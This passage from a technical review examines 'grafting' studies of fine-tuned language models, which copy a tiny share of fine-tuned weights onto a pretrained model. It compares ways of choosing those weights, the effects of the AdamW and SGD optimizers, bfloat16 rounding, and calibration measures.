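The older measure, a single threshold on accuracy, is much more lenient on tasks that the pretrained model can already partly do. On SST-2, the pretrained model has 84 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy (see the column for copying nothing), so a graft could lose almost a third of the gain from fine-tuning and still pass the 95 percent test. On QNLI, a graft can lose only about 12 percent of the gain and still pass.

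Measuring the share of the gain recovered lowers the weakest results most. Panigrahi and colleagues give no random-graft scores for GPT-2, but SNLI has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33. From that baseline, the 64-shot graft's score of 50.4 recovers 75 percent of the gain, compared with 90 percent using the ratio of accuracies. If the pretrained GPT-2 does better than guessing, the true share is lower.

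### Agreement between the graft and the fine-tuned model

Two models with equal accuracy can fail on different examples, so Panigrahi and colleagues also measure agreement, the share of test examples on which the graft and the fully fine-tuned model give the same label. For RoBERTa-base in the 4096-shot setting, agreement averages 95.2 percent on the single-sentence tasks and 88.9 percent on the two-sentence tasks. Their text gives 93 and 86 percent, which does not match their table. For GPT-2 small, the averages are about 93 and 84 percent.

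High agreement is partly a by-product of high accuracy, since two models that are both usually right must usually agree. If two models with accuracies p and q made their errors independently on a two-class task, they would agree on a share of

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

of the examples, where the first term covers cases in which both are right and the second those in which both are wrong. For SST-2 this gives 0.923 × 0.924 + 0.077 × 0.076, or about 86 percent, and for QNLI about 76 percent. The observed figures are 95.3 and 88.9 percent, so the graft's errors overlap with the fine-tuned model's far more than chance would produce.

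When a task has two classes, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree, so the overlap between their errors can also be calculated. On QNLI, the fine-tuned and grafted models disagree on 11.1 percent of examples, and the fine-tuned model is 3.3 points more accurate. Only the fine-tuned model is therefore right on 7.2 percent of examples, and only the grafted model on 3.9 percent. The fine-tuned model is wrong on 12 percent of examples in total, so both are wrong on 8.1 percent, and the grafted model repeats about two thirds of the fine-tuned model's errors. The same calculation for SST-2 also gives roughly two thirds.

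This agreement fits the idea that the graft carries over the particular solution that fine-tuning found, but doesn't establish it, because some examples are ambiguous or wrongly labelled and most models will fail on them. Measuring the agreement between two full fine-tunes of the same pretrained model on different training samples would settle the question. If those also agreed on 95 percent of SST-2, the graft's agreement would be weak evidence that it inherited that particular solution. Panigrahi and colleagues do not report how often two such fine-tunes agree.

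### Grafts of 1 percent on other models

Across twelve tasks, He and colleagues' 1 percent grafts for RoBERTa-base keep an average of 99.1 percent of the fine-tuned performance. The lowest, on MRPC, keeps 97.3 percent. The fine-tuned models average 81.1, almost the same as the 81.3 that Panigrahi and colleagues' 64-shot models average on those tasks. The 1 percent grafts average 80.4 and the 0.01 percent grafts 79.2, so a hundredfold increase in graft size again adds about one point. The next table gives He and colleagues' scores for CLIP and GPT2-XL.

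| Model | Test | Fine-tuned | Graft, 1% | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | SUN397 (scenes) | 75.3 | 73.1 | 97.1 |
| CLIP | Stanford Cars (car models) | 77.7 | 77.2 | 99.4 |
| CLIP | RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 96.1 | 95.5 | 99.4 |
| CLIP | EuroSAT (land use from satellite) | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| CLIP | SVHN (house numbers) | 97.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| CLIP | GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.7 | 97.3 | 98.6 |
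| CLIP | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| CLIP | DTD (textures) | 79.4 | 78.1 | 98.4 |
| GPT2-XL | MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 27.3 | 26.4 | 96.7 |
| GPT2-XL | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48.8 | 43.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT2-XL | ARC (school science questions) | 47.2 | 47.5 | 100.6 |

The vision results are consistent and show that sparse grafts also work outside text classification. The GPT2-XL results are much weaker evidence. He and colleagues report that the grafts average 95.3 percent of the fine-tuned score, and they attribute the shortfall to learning the masks from substitute datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). That is plausible, especially for TruthfulQA, but they changed the model and the kind of data at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate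 the effects of the two changes.

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25. The fine-tuned model scores only 2.3 points above that and the graft 1.4, so the graft keeps 97 percent of the accuracy but only about 60 percent of the margin over guessing. Differences this small are weak evidence either way. He and colleagues had to test dozens of publicly shared GPT2-XL fine-tunes to find three that were noticeably better than the pretrained model on a measurable task, so there was little gain for a graft to recover.

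### What a graft takes to store

A 0.01 percent graft of RoBERTa-base takes 68 kilobytes at four bytes per number, and half of that holds the positions of the selected weights. Storing the gap between each selected weight and the next takes less space. The average gap is 10,000, and two bytes can hold any gap up to 65,535, so the positions shrink to about 17 kilobytes, close to the theoretical minimum of 16 for an arbitrary set of that size. The whole graft then takes about 51 kilobytes. Storing a thousand fine-tuned versions this way would take about 51 megabytes plus one copy of the pretrained model, compared with 340 gigabytes for a thousand full sets of trainable weights.

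Storage alone is not a strong reason to prefer a graft, however. The smallest adapters that Panigrahi and colleagues trained have about 0.025 percent as many parameters as the model, take up roughly 85 kilobytes, and need no list of positions. They average 88.5 on SST-2, AG News, QNLI and QQP, compared with 86.1 for the 0.01 percent graft, though the adapters' confidence estimates are less reliable. LoRA at its lowest-rank setting takes up about 170 kilobytes and averages 88.2, the same as full fine-tuning. A developer who only wants a small, accurate file would do better to train one of these from the start. A graft is more useful to someone who already has a fully fine-tuned model and wants to compress or study it.

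### Larger language models

Several papers from 2026 copy parts of one language model into another, but the parts are much larger. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with models such as Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, and LLaMA-2-13B. They fed the same inputs to two related models, for example a general assistant and a version specialised in mathematics, and looked for the channels whose activity differed most. A channel is one output of a module and depends on a whole row of weights. In the 7-billion-weight model, the top 1 percent is 17,505 channels, which probably involve tens of millions of weights.

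Jin and colleagues then copied the changes in those rows into the weaker model and briefly fine-tuned all of its weights on 1,500 examples per ability. They report that this recovers abilities that specialised training had damaged and works better than the brief fine-tuning alone. But a graft is supposed to measure what the copied weights achieve by themselves, and the final scores do not, because the fine-tuning changes every weight.

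*Beyond Learning* (2026) describes transplanting whole modules between Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, two versions of a small Microsoft model, without further training. Its "recovery" score is the fraction of the gap between the two models that the transplant closes, the same measure as the share of the gain. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) reports an experiment with larger pieces, in which entire layers of a model trained for reasoning replace the matching layers of an instruction-tuned model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses "grafting" differently, for training an update on the pretrained model and then adding the whole update to the instruction-tuned version, with no mask to select weights.

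None of these experiments copies a sparse selection of individual weights, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 0.01 percent result on a larger language model. The 1 percent grafts on GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, come closest, but their results are the least convincing of the set. It is also unclear how small a graft on a larger model should be. A model with 7 billion weights should need only 8,500 of them, about 0.0001 percent, if a task needs a fixed number of weights, but 700,000 if it needs a fixed share. Results from RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 small don't settle the question, because the two models are about the same size and still differ fivefold in the graft they need.

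## Which weights the mask selects, compared with simpler rules

Learning a mask takes about as much computation as fine-tuning, so a rule that chose the weights equally well with less computation would be useful. Panigrahi and colleagues compare the learned mask with four simpler rules.

| Rule | What it needs | Which weights it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | both models, labelled examples | those whose movements, copied together, lower the loss |
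| Largest movement | both models | those that changed most in fine-tuning, in either direction |
| FISH mask | the pretrained model, examples of the task | those to which the pretrained model's predictions are most sensitive |
| Biases only | nothing | the constants that layers add to their outputs |
| Random | nothing | an arbitrary set |

### The weights that moved most

An obvious rule is to copy the weights that moved most, and for very short training it would be the right one. One step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η moves weight i by −η × g_i, where g_i is the loss gradient. The estimated change in the loss from copying that weight is its movement times its gradient, or −η × g_i², so ranking the weights by size of movement or by estimated benefit gives the same list.

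Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and the two lists diverge. A weight may change a lot to fit a few unusual training examples, or move early and become redundant once other weights have changed. Panigrahi and colleagues plot accuracy against graft size for both rules and find that the learned region gives much higher accuracy when the graft is small. He and colleagues find the same on twelve language tasks. In their merging experiments, the movement rule works best with 5 to 10 percent of the weights, and the learned mask with about 1 percent.

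In the merged models, the movement rule comes close to the learned masks on average. With 5 percent of the weights per task, it averages 0.734 on the language tasks, against 0.759 for learned masks of 1 percent, and scores higher on eight of the twelve. The learned masks have the higher average because of TREC (0.782 against 0.462), QNLI (0.734 against 0.558) and Subj (0.820 against 0.762). On GPT2-XL, the movement rule averages 0.359 against 0.367 and scores higher on two of the three tests. Merged scores are an imperfect guide to a region's quality, because each task can also benefit from weights selected for the others. On RTE, the model merged by movement scores 0.688, higher than the 0.643 of the model fine-tuned on RTE alone.

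The movement rule needs no labelled examples, so it's a reasonable choice for someone who has none and can accept a larger region. It does not find the 8,500 weights that account for most of the fine-tuned model's performance on a task.

### Random weights and biases

Random grafts hardly change the pretrained model. Even a random 1 percent, or 850,000 weights, adds at most two points on any of the four tasks that Panigrahi and colleagues tested. This is a weak control, because even if fine-tuning had spread the skill evenly over the whole network, a random 1 percent would carry only about 1 percent of the change and do little. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report a stricter control that draws random weights from the same layers and the same types of weight as the learned region. That would show whether the individual weights matter or only the part of the network they belong to.

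Regions restricted to biases perform poorly, even though they can be twelve times as large as the usual graft. RoBERTa-base has about 101,000 biases outside the frozen parts, or 0.12 percent of the trainable weights. Yet BitFit, which trains only the biases, reaches 87.8 on QNLI in the same setting, against 88.0 for full fine-tuning. When all 85 million weights train together, most of the improvement evidently comes from changes to the other weights, and the changes to the biases are not enough by themselves.

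### The weights the model is most sensitive to

The FISH mask comes from Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*. It ranks weights by their Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a small change in a weight. For an input x, one draws a label y according to the probabilities that the model itself assigns, and calculates the slope of the log of that probability with respect to the weight. The Fisher information is the average squared slope:

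F_i = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²

Changing weight i by a small amount δ shifts the predicted probabilities by about ½ × F_i × δ² in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Sung and colleagues calculate F for every weight once, before training, and then train only the k weights with the largest values. Calculating F takes little compute because a fairly small number of examples gives a reliable mask.

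Panigrahi and colleagues instead use the FISH mask to choose which weights of the pretrained model to replace with their values from ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the results for RoBERTa-base with 4,096 examples per class and grafts of 0.01 percent of the weights. The shares of the gain again use the random graft as the baseline in place of the pretrained model.

| Task | Random | FISH mask | Learned mask | Fine-tuned | Share of the gain, FISH | Share of the gain, learned | Overlap of the two regions |
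|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 90% | 101% | 9.2% |
| AG News | 65.8 | 80.3 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 54% | 94% | 7.6% |
| QNLI | 50.7 | 65.1 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 39% | 91% | 8.1% |
| QQP | 51.6 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 19% | 88% | 11.4% |

On average, the FISH graft scores 12.8 points below the learned one. It also varies much more between training samples, with a spread of 8.9 points on QNLI and 10.5 on QQP, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 for the learned graft.

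A larger FISH region usually scores higher. With 0.1 percent of the weights, it reaches 81.3 on QNLI and 73.8 on QQP. AG News is an exception, where the score falls from 82.4 at 0.1 percent to 71.8 at 1 percent, with a spread of 13 points. Fine-tuned values were trained to work together, so copying some of them without the rest can hurt performance. The learned mask is less prone to this problem because the search checks the loss of the whole graft at every step.

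Sensitivity alone is a poor guide because the Fisher information doesn't measure how far fine-tuning moved a weight, and copying a sensitive weight that barely moved achieves little. In the earlier four-weight example, the squared gradients would select weights 3 and 2, which would lower the loss by an estimated 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the best pair.

Squaring the slopes also discards their signs. Suppose two examples give one weight slopes of +5 and −5, and another weight slopes of +2 and +2. The average squares are 25 and 4, so the Fisher information ranks the first weight higher, although its slopes cancel and training would leave it roughly where it was. Finally, the FISH mask is based on the pretrained model, before any other weight has changed.

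The FISH mask may still work well for its original purpose, which is to pick weights that will then be trained, and for much larger grafts. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) describes an experiment with BERT-large, a network about three times the size of BERT-base, in which half of the weights keep their fine-tuned values and the other half return to their pretrained ones. This graft is five thousand times the usual size. The paper replaces the Fisher information in that experiment with the running total of squared gradients that many optimizers already store, and gets almost the same performance.

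### How different the two regions are

Panigrahi and colleagues describe the overlap between the learned and FISH regions as minimal, below 10 percent, but it is below 10 percent on only three of the four tasks. They measure overlap as the number of weights in both regions divided by the number in at least one. For two regions of 8,500 weights, an overlap of 8.1 percent means that they share nearly 1,300 weights, or 15 percent of each region. Two regions of that size chosen at random would share about one weight.

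So the two rules' selections overlap far more than they would by chance, but most of the selected weights still differ. Part of the overlap may arise because both rules select heavily from the same small part of the network. LayerNorm, a component described below, has only 36,864 weights in RoBERTa-base. If each rule drew half of its region from there at random, the two regions would share about 490 weights by chance alone.

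### Why SST-2 barely separates the methods

The FISH graft is 1.6 points behind the learned one on SST-2, compared with 19.6 on QNLI. The gap is probably smaller on SST-2 because there is less to recover, as fine-tuning adds 14.5 points there and 37.3 on QNLI.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the FISH graft also recovers a larger share of the gain on SST-2, 90 percent against 39. Fine-tuning seems to have less left to do on SST-2. With the prompt "It was" and a blank, the pretrained model already chooses correctly between "great" and "terrible" for more than three quarters of the reviews. Much of the remaining error could come from a general lean towards one of the two words, which many different small sets of weights could correct. On QNLI the pretrained model has no usable preference to correct, and fine-tuning has to teach it to compare two sentences. One could test this by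 leaving the pretrained model unchanged and adjusting only the threshold at which it chooses "great" over "terrible". If that alone brought SST-2 close to 90, the task would be a poor test of any localization method.

The 1.6-point difference is probably real, since the spreads are only 0.1 and 0.3, and it amounts to about a fifth more errors. But someone who tested a new selection rule only on SST-2 could easily conclude that any sensible rule works.

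### Setting the other weights to zero

All of these rules return the unselected weights to their pretrained values. Panigrahi and colleagues also tried the lottery-ticket version, which sets the unselected weights to zero without retraining the others. With this version, even regions that kept 90 percent of the weights failed to capture any skill.

The result shows that the 8,500 selected weights are useless without the pretrained network around them. They adjust a network that already processes language rather than forming a small classifier of their own. Chen and colleagues' tickets for BERT worked with far fewer weights than the full model, but they retrained those weights. Gong and colleagues reported a much sparser "lottery ticket" in 2022. As Panigrahi and colleagues read that paper, it leaves the unselected weights at their pretrained values, so the ticket is closer to a graft and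 is not a counterexample.

It is still surprising that the search fails even when it keeps 90 percent of the weights, and the way it works may account for some of this. Lottery-ticket pruning normally removes the weights closest to zero, which a network can often spare. If Panigrahi and colleagues also started this search from the weights that moved most, the tenth they set to zero was roughly the tenth that moved least, and it would have included many large pretrained weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports "supermasks", which give an untrained network above-chance accuracy just by setting some of its weights to zero. So although this particular search finds no region that has the skill when the other weights are zero, such a region may still exist.

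### Where the selected weights lie

Each of RoBERTa-base's twelve layers has an attention module, which lets every token collect information from the others. Its query and key weights determine which tokens to draw on, and its value weights determine what information to take from them. A feed-forward module then processes each token separately. Its first layer expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, and its second reduces them back to 768. Each module also has a LayerNorm, which rescales the 768 numbers to a standard range, then multiplies each by its own learned gain and adds its own learned bias.

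Panigrahi and colleagues find the learned region mainly in the middle layers for most tasks, with AG News as the exception. Most of the selected weights are value weights, weights in the first feed-forward layer, or LayerNorm weights. The LayerNorm weights are spread evenly over the twelve layers for every task, while the distribution of the other two types varies by task.

These three types differ enormously in size, which affects how remarkable each finding is.

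| Type of weight | Number in RoBERTa-base | Share of trainable weights |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 36,864 | 0.04% |
| Attention value | 7.1 million | 8% |
| First feed-forward layer | 28.3 million | 33% |
| All others | 49.6 million | 58% |

A random region would take a third of its weights from the first feed-forward layer. It would take only about four from LayerNorm, so a mask that takes many more selects LayerNorm weights far more often than chance. This is probably because the same small change tends to have a larger effect in LayerNorm. A LayerNorm gain scales one of the 768 numbers for every token, while an entry in a large matrix controls only the connection between one input and one output.

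He et al., by contrast, report that their 1 percent regions lie mostly in LayerNorm, that regions for different tasks occupy different layers, and that early layers seldom appear. They find the same pattern in GPT2-XL and in CLIP's image encoder. They suggest that LayerNorm has to adjust because the fine-tuning data differ from the pretraining data.

The claim about LayerNorm cannot be literally true, because a 1 percent region of RoBERTa-base has about 850,000 weights, and all the LayerNorm weights together would fill only 4 percent of it. In GPT2-XL they would fill about 2 percent of such a region. The percentages in He and colleagues' plots are "the proportion of localized parameters in each component", which probably means the share of each component's weights that the mask selected. If so, the two papers largely agree. The mask selects a much larger share of the LayerNorm weights than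 of any others, but nearly all of a 1 percent graft must lie in the large matrices.

The remaining difference is about layers, and several features of the experiments could explain it. The regions differ a hundredfold in size, and weights added to a graft after the first 8,500 may lie elsewhere. The search by He and colleagues mostly removes weights from the mask and learns from 64 examples per class, whereas the original mostly adds weights and by default learns from 4,096.

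The fine-tuned models also differ. He and colleagues say they follow the original procedure, but their learning rate is 0.00002, which is 50 to 500 times lower than the rates Panigrahi and colleagues list. At a very low rate, each weight moves roughly in proportion to its early gradients, which would favour the most sensitive weights, including LayerNorm. This is only a guess. Learning masks of the same size on both sets of models would test it and show whether the map depends on the task or on the training recipe.

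### Where fine-tuning changes larger models

Research from 2025 on larger models mostly measures where weights change, as the largest-movement rule does, and does not directly show which changes a task needs. The studies also found the changes in different places.

*CoCo-CoLa* (2025) compares versions of the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models fine-tuned on the same questions in different languages. The later layers change most, such as the last 14 in the versions with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts Llama-3.1-8B to languages such as Nepali by training a selected part of the network. The largest changes are again in the later layers. The feed-forward weights that reduce the signal to its original width change three to five times as much as those that expand it, whereas the RoBERTa grafts favour the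 expanding layer. But the training was confined to weights chosen in advance, so the location of the changes partly reflects that choice.

In *Memorization* (2025), LoRA training made a Llama model reproduce books from its pretraining data. The significant changes were in yet another place, mainly the early layers, where the share of attention weights affected was about seven times that of feed-forward weights. Recalling a text the model has already seen is a very different task from classifying a sentence, so there is no reason to expect the same weights to be involved.

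The share of weights that change also depends on the training method. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards or preferences instead of correct answers. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights changed by at most 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, the kind used in all the grafting experiments, left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread about evenly across layers and types of matrix, except that LayerNorm hardly changed.

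The number format may explain why that last finding appears to directly contradict the grafting results. Mukherjee and colleagues examined models that store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values lie 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2. A LayerNorm gain slightly above 1 would have to move by about 0.004 before its stored value changed, while a matrix entry of 0.01 would have to move by only 0.00003. Rounding could therefore erase small but useful changes to LayerNorm.

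## Why the optimizer used in fine-tuning matters

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for almost all their models. When they fine-tuned with AdamW, which most developers of large language models use, they found no good sparse graft on either of the two tasks they tried.

### How SGD and AdamW move a weight

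SGD changes weight i by −η × g_i, where η is the learning rate and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, so a weight whose gradient is 100 times as large as another's moves 100 times as far.

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). With the usual settings, they update at every step as

m_i ← 0.9 × m_i + 0.1 × g_i
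v_i ← 0.999 × v_i + 0.001 × g_i²

and the weight then moves by

−η × m_i / (√v_i + ε)

Both averages start at zero, so AdamW first scales them up to correct for the early steps. The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. The "W" stands for weight decay, a separate step that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero.

If a weight's gradient stays the same from step to step, m equals g and √v equals the size of g. The fraction is then 1 or −1, and the weight moves by η whether its gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while v does not, and the weight hardly moves. AdamW therefore responds mainly to how consistent a gradient is. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also describes the size of an Adam update as depending mostly on how gradients change over time.

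### Grafts from models trained with AdamW

With the embeddings frozen, SGD and AdamW give RoBERTa-base similar accuracy. But when Panigrahi and colleagues searched for grafts in prompt-trained models for SST-2 and QNLI, the grafts from AdamW-trained models did much worse at small sizes. Two models can evidently do a task equally well even when a graft of a few thousand weights works well for only one of them. Any claim about where a skill is stored therefore needs to specify the optimizer.

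They could restore the sparse grafts by adding a penalty during fine-tuning, so that AdamW minimised

task loss + 0.001 × (sum of |θ_i − θ_pre,i| over all weights)

This L1 penalty applies to the total movement of the weights, so it changes the fine-tuned model itself. The L1 penalty that He and colleagues later put on the mask only changes which weights the search selects from a finished model.

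Grafting was originally meant to examine an ordinary fine-tuned model as it is, and this repair changes how the model is trained. The experiment shows how to train a model with AdamW so that it can be grafted, but it doesn't locate the skill in a model already trained without the penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues tried one penalty strength on two tasks and left a wider test to future work.

### A hypothesis about the cause

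Panigrahi and colleagues don't explain why the optimizers differ on single tasks. A likely explanation is that AdamW spreads the useful change over many more weights, because it moves weights with small gradients nearly as far as those with large ones. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

In an invented example, the gradients of two weights, A and B, stay fixed at −1 and −0.01 for ten steps. SGD uses a learning rate of 0.01 and AdamW uses 0.001. As before, a weight's movement times its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if a graft copied only that weight.

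| Weight | Gradient | Movement with SGD | Estimated change in loss | Movement with AdamW | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| B | −0.01 | 0.001 | −0.00001 | 0.01 | −0.0001 |

If weight A's gradient is 100 times weight B's, SGD moves A 100 times as far, and each unit of that movement reduces the loss 100 times as much. Copying A therefore reduces the loss 10,000 times as much as copying B. AdamW moves both weights about the same distance, so copying A reduces the loss only 100 times as much.

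Suppose the network has one weight like A and 1,000 like B, and both optimizers lower the loss by an estimated 0.11. After SGD, a graft of weight A alone recovers 91 percent of that reduction. After AdamW, it recovers only 9 percent, and a graft would need A and about 890 of the other weights to recover 90 percent. In RoBERTa-base, a 0.01 percent graft leaves out 9,999 weights for every one it copies, so even very small contributions from the rest could add up to most of the improvement.

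The penalty fits this account because its slope is the same for every weight that has moved, however slightly, so it holds back weights whose gradients are smaller than the penalty strength. In the example, a penalty of strength 0.1 would push B back whenever it left its pretrained value, because 0.1 outweighs B's gradient of 0.01. A would still have a net gradient of −0.9, which AdamW rescales to a full step. Nearly all the improvement would then come from A, although training would need about ten times as many steps to lower the loss by the same amount.

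Real gradients are noisier than those in the example. A weight with a small gradient may also have an inconsistent one, so AdamW would move it very little and the change would be less spread out than the example suggests. One could check this by computing movement times gradient for every weight in two models fine-tuned on the same task, one with SGD and one with AdamW, and comparing how quickly the largest values add up to the total.

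The search settings may also explain why no good sparse grafts were found in models trained with AdamW. The speed of the mask search depends on how far the weights moved, and its fixed settings work for models trained with SGD. If AdamW typically moves weights by a different amount, the same settings may add far too few weights or far too many. Panigrahi and colleagues write that AdamW fine-tuning "does not" contain good sparse grafts, but they showed only that this search did not find any. A search with settings adjusted for AdamW would be a fairer test.

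### Eight tasks at once

Panigrahi and colleagues also trained their eight-task RoBERTa-base model with AdamW and again learned a mask for each task. This model contained sparse task-specific grafts even without a penalty, although the eight tasks included SST-2 and QNLI, on which AdamW had failed. The regions for different tasks overlapped little, and each graft helped only its own task and closely related ones. Adding the 0.001 penalty on movement made no clear difference.

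Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on several tasks at once encourages a model to localize its skills. They don't test this, and the spreading hypothesis alone would not predict it, since AdamW rescales steps the same way regardless of the number of tasks.

The hypothesis can perhaps be stretched to fit the multi-task result. In the multi-task recipe each batch comes from one randomly chosen dataset, so a weight that slightly helps one task and slightly hurts another gets gradients of alternating sign. Its average m would stay near zero and AdamW would barely move it, while a weight that matters a great deal to one task would still move. That would remove many of the small, scattered changes that single-task training keeps. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. The multi-task search began from an empty base mask, while the single-task searches usually began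 from the weights that had moved most. The SGD version of the multi-task run also took eight times as many steps as a single task, and the AdamW version presumably did as well. Training an AdamW model on SST-2 alone for that long, and searching it from an empty mask, would show whether the number of tasks is what matters.

### A linear head instead of a prompt

How the model produces its label seems to matter much less than the optimizer. Panigrahi and colleagues found that sparse grafts from models with a linear head worked as well as those from prompt-trained models. These grafts apparently came from models trained with SGD, the paper's default optimizer, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a linear head is combined with AdamW.

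### What this means for the 1 percent grafts

The 0.01 percent result therefore comes from models trained with an optimizer that few people now use for language models. He and colleagues studied larger grafts, but their evidence on AdamW is unclear.

The paper reports using SGD for RoBERTa-base, but its very low learning rate of 0.00002 is typical of AdamW and unusual for plain SGD. If the experiments actually used AdamW, they are good evidence that 1 percent grafts still work with it, but if they used SGD as reported, they provide no evidence about AdamW. The released code might show which optimizer was used.

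He and colleagues did not train the other models themselves. They took the CLIP models from an earlier study and the GPT2-XL models from Hugging Face, a public collection, and they don't state the optimizer for either. If the CLIP models were trained with AdamW, then a 1 percent graft can keep about 99 percent of an AdamW model's accuracy. That would still be compatible with the spreading hypothesis, which predicts only that AdamW models need larger grafts.

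There is no good reason to assume that grafting 0.01 percent of the weights will be enough for a large language model fine-tuned with AdamW. A developer who plans to graft could add a penalty during fine-tuning for moving weights away from their pretrained values, but would have to check the accuracy of the result, because the only evidence that the penalty helps comes from RoBERTa-base.

### Few weights changed, or few changes needed

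Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that some kinds of training change only a small part of a large language model. The RoBERTa grafts are evidence for a different claim, that fine-tuning may change nearly all of the weights while only a few of those changes matter.

If fine-tuning leaves 80 percent of the weights unchanged, copying the other 20 percent onto the pretrained model necessarily reproduces the fine-tuned model. This doesn't show whether copying far fewer weights would be enough. In the reinforcement learning runs that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, at least about 4 percent of the weights changed, 400 times as many as a 0.01 percent graft copies.

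They also repeated the training with every weight frozen except the ones that had changed, using both direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that rewards intermediate reasoning steps. The restricted DPO model averaged 41.9 on five tests, against 40.3 for the unrestricted one, and the restricted PRIME model scored 72.2 on competition mathematics, against 69.8. More than 90 percent of the weights ended at practically the same values in both versions. This is good evidence that training didn't need the frozen weights, but the experiment retrained a large region of the model, while a graft copies a tiny one.

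The data seem to matter more than the type of training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged in one case and 69 percent in another, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only 7 to 8 percent unchanged. They conclude that training on text to which the model already assigns high probability requires fewer changes. Differences in learning rate may also have contributed, since they compared published models as well as their own.

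### How rounding hides small changes

The earlier count used a fixed tolerance of 0.00001 to decide whether a weight had changed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) calls this unreliable for bfloat16, where the gap between neighbouring values depends on the size of the weight. With a check adapted to the format, it reports that 0.6 to 18.8 percent of weights were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning and 36 to 92 percent after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but its range starts much lower than the 68.5 percent in the earlier count.

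AdamW can also make an update look sparse when the weights are stored in bfloat16. Its step is at most about as large as the learning rate, and rounding cancels any step smaller than half the gap to the next bfloat16 value. Training programs usually avoid this by keeping a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps can add up. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B without such a copy. At a learning rate of 0.000005, about 90 percent of the weights could never move because they were further from zero than a threshold of roughly 0.0013 to 0.0026. The share was 99 percent at a learning rate ten times lower and 36 to 46 percent at one ten times higher.

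This happened in supervised fine-tuning as well as in DPO, so a sparse update is not by itself evidence about the task. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that, without a 32-bit copy of the weights, the share of weights that change grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate until it levels off.

Even when training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, saving the model in bfloat16 can round away small changes. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B at 32-bit precision. After rounding to bfloat16, 47.8 percent of the weights were identical to their starting values, compared with 47.9 percent in the published model. Most of those weights had changed, but by too little to survive rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a more extreme case, reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Almost none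 of the bfloat16 weights differed between one update of the working copy and the next, because rounding removed most of the changes in the 32-bit weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* identifies the same cause. At a typical learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.01 would need about thirty full steps in one direction before its stored value changed.

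If a model works well after rounding has erased half of its changes, those changes were evidently unnecessary, which is weak evidence that part of the update can suffice. Shiromani comes closest to testing this further. He measures "leverage", how much more an update shifts a model's predictions than a random change of the same size would. In the DPO update for Tülu 3, an 8-billion-weight model, zeroing more of the small changes raised the share of zero entries from 76 to 92 percent but altered the leverage by less than 10 percent. However, leverage is relative to the size of the update and measures shifts on general text, so it can't show how much task accuracy remains. The remaining 8 percent of entries, which are nonzero, would also make a graft 800 times larger than the usual one.

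## Calibration of grafted models

A classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and its confidence is the probability of the label it chooses. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80 percent confidence are correct. Calibration matters when people act on the confidence, as when a company lets a model handle the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to staff. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks tend to be overconfident, even though they are more accurate than older ones.

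The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the test predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence (Guo and colleagues used 15) and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number. Suppose a model makes 80 predictions at 95 percent confidence and gets 85 percent of them right, then makes 20 at 65 percent confidence and gets 60 percent right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 percent.

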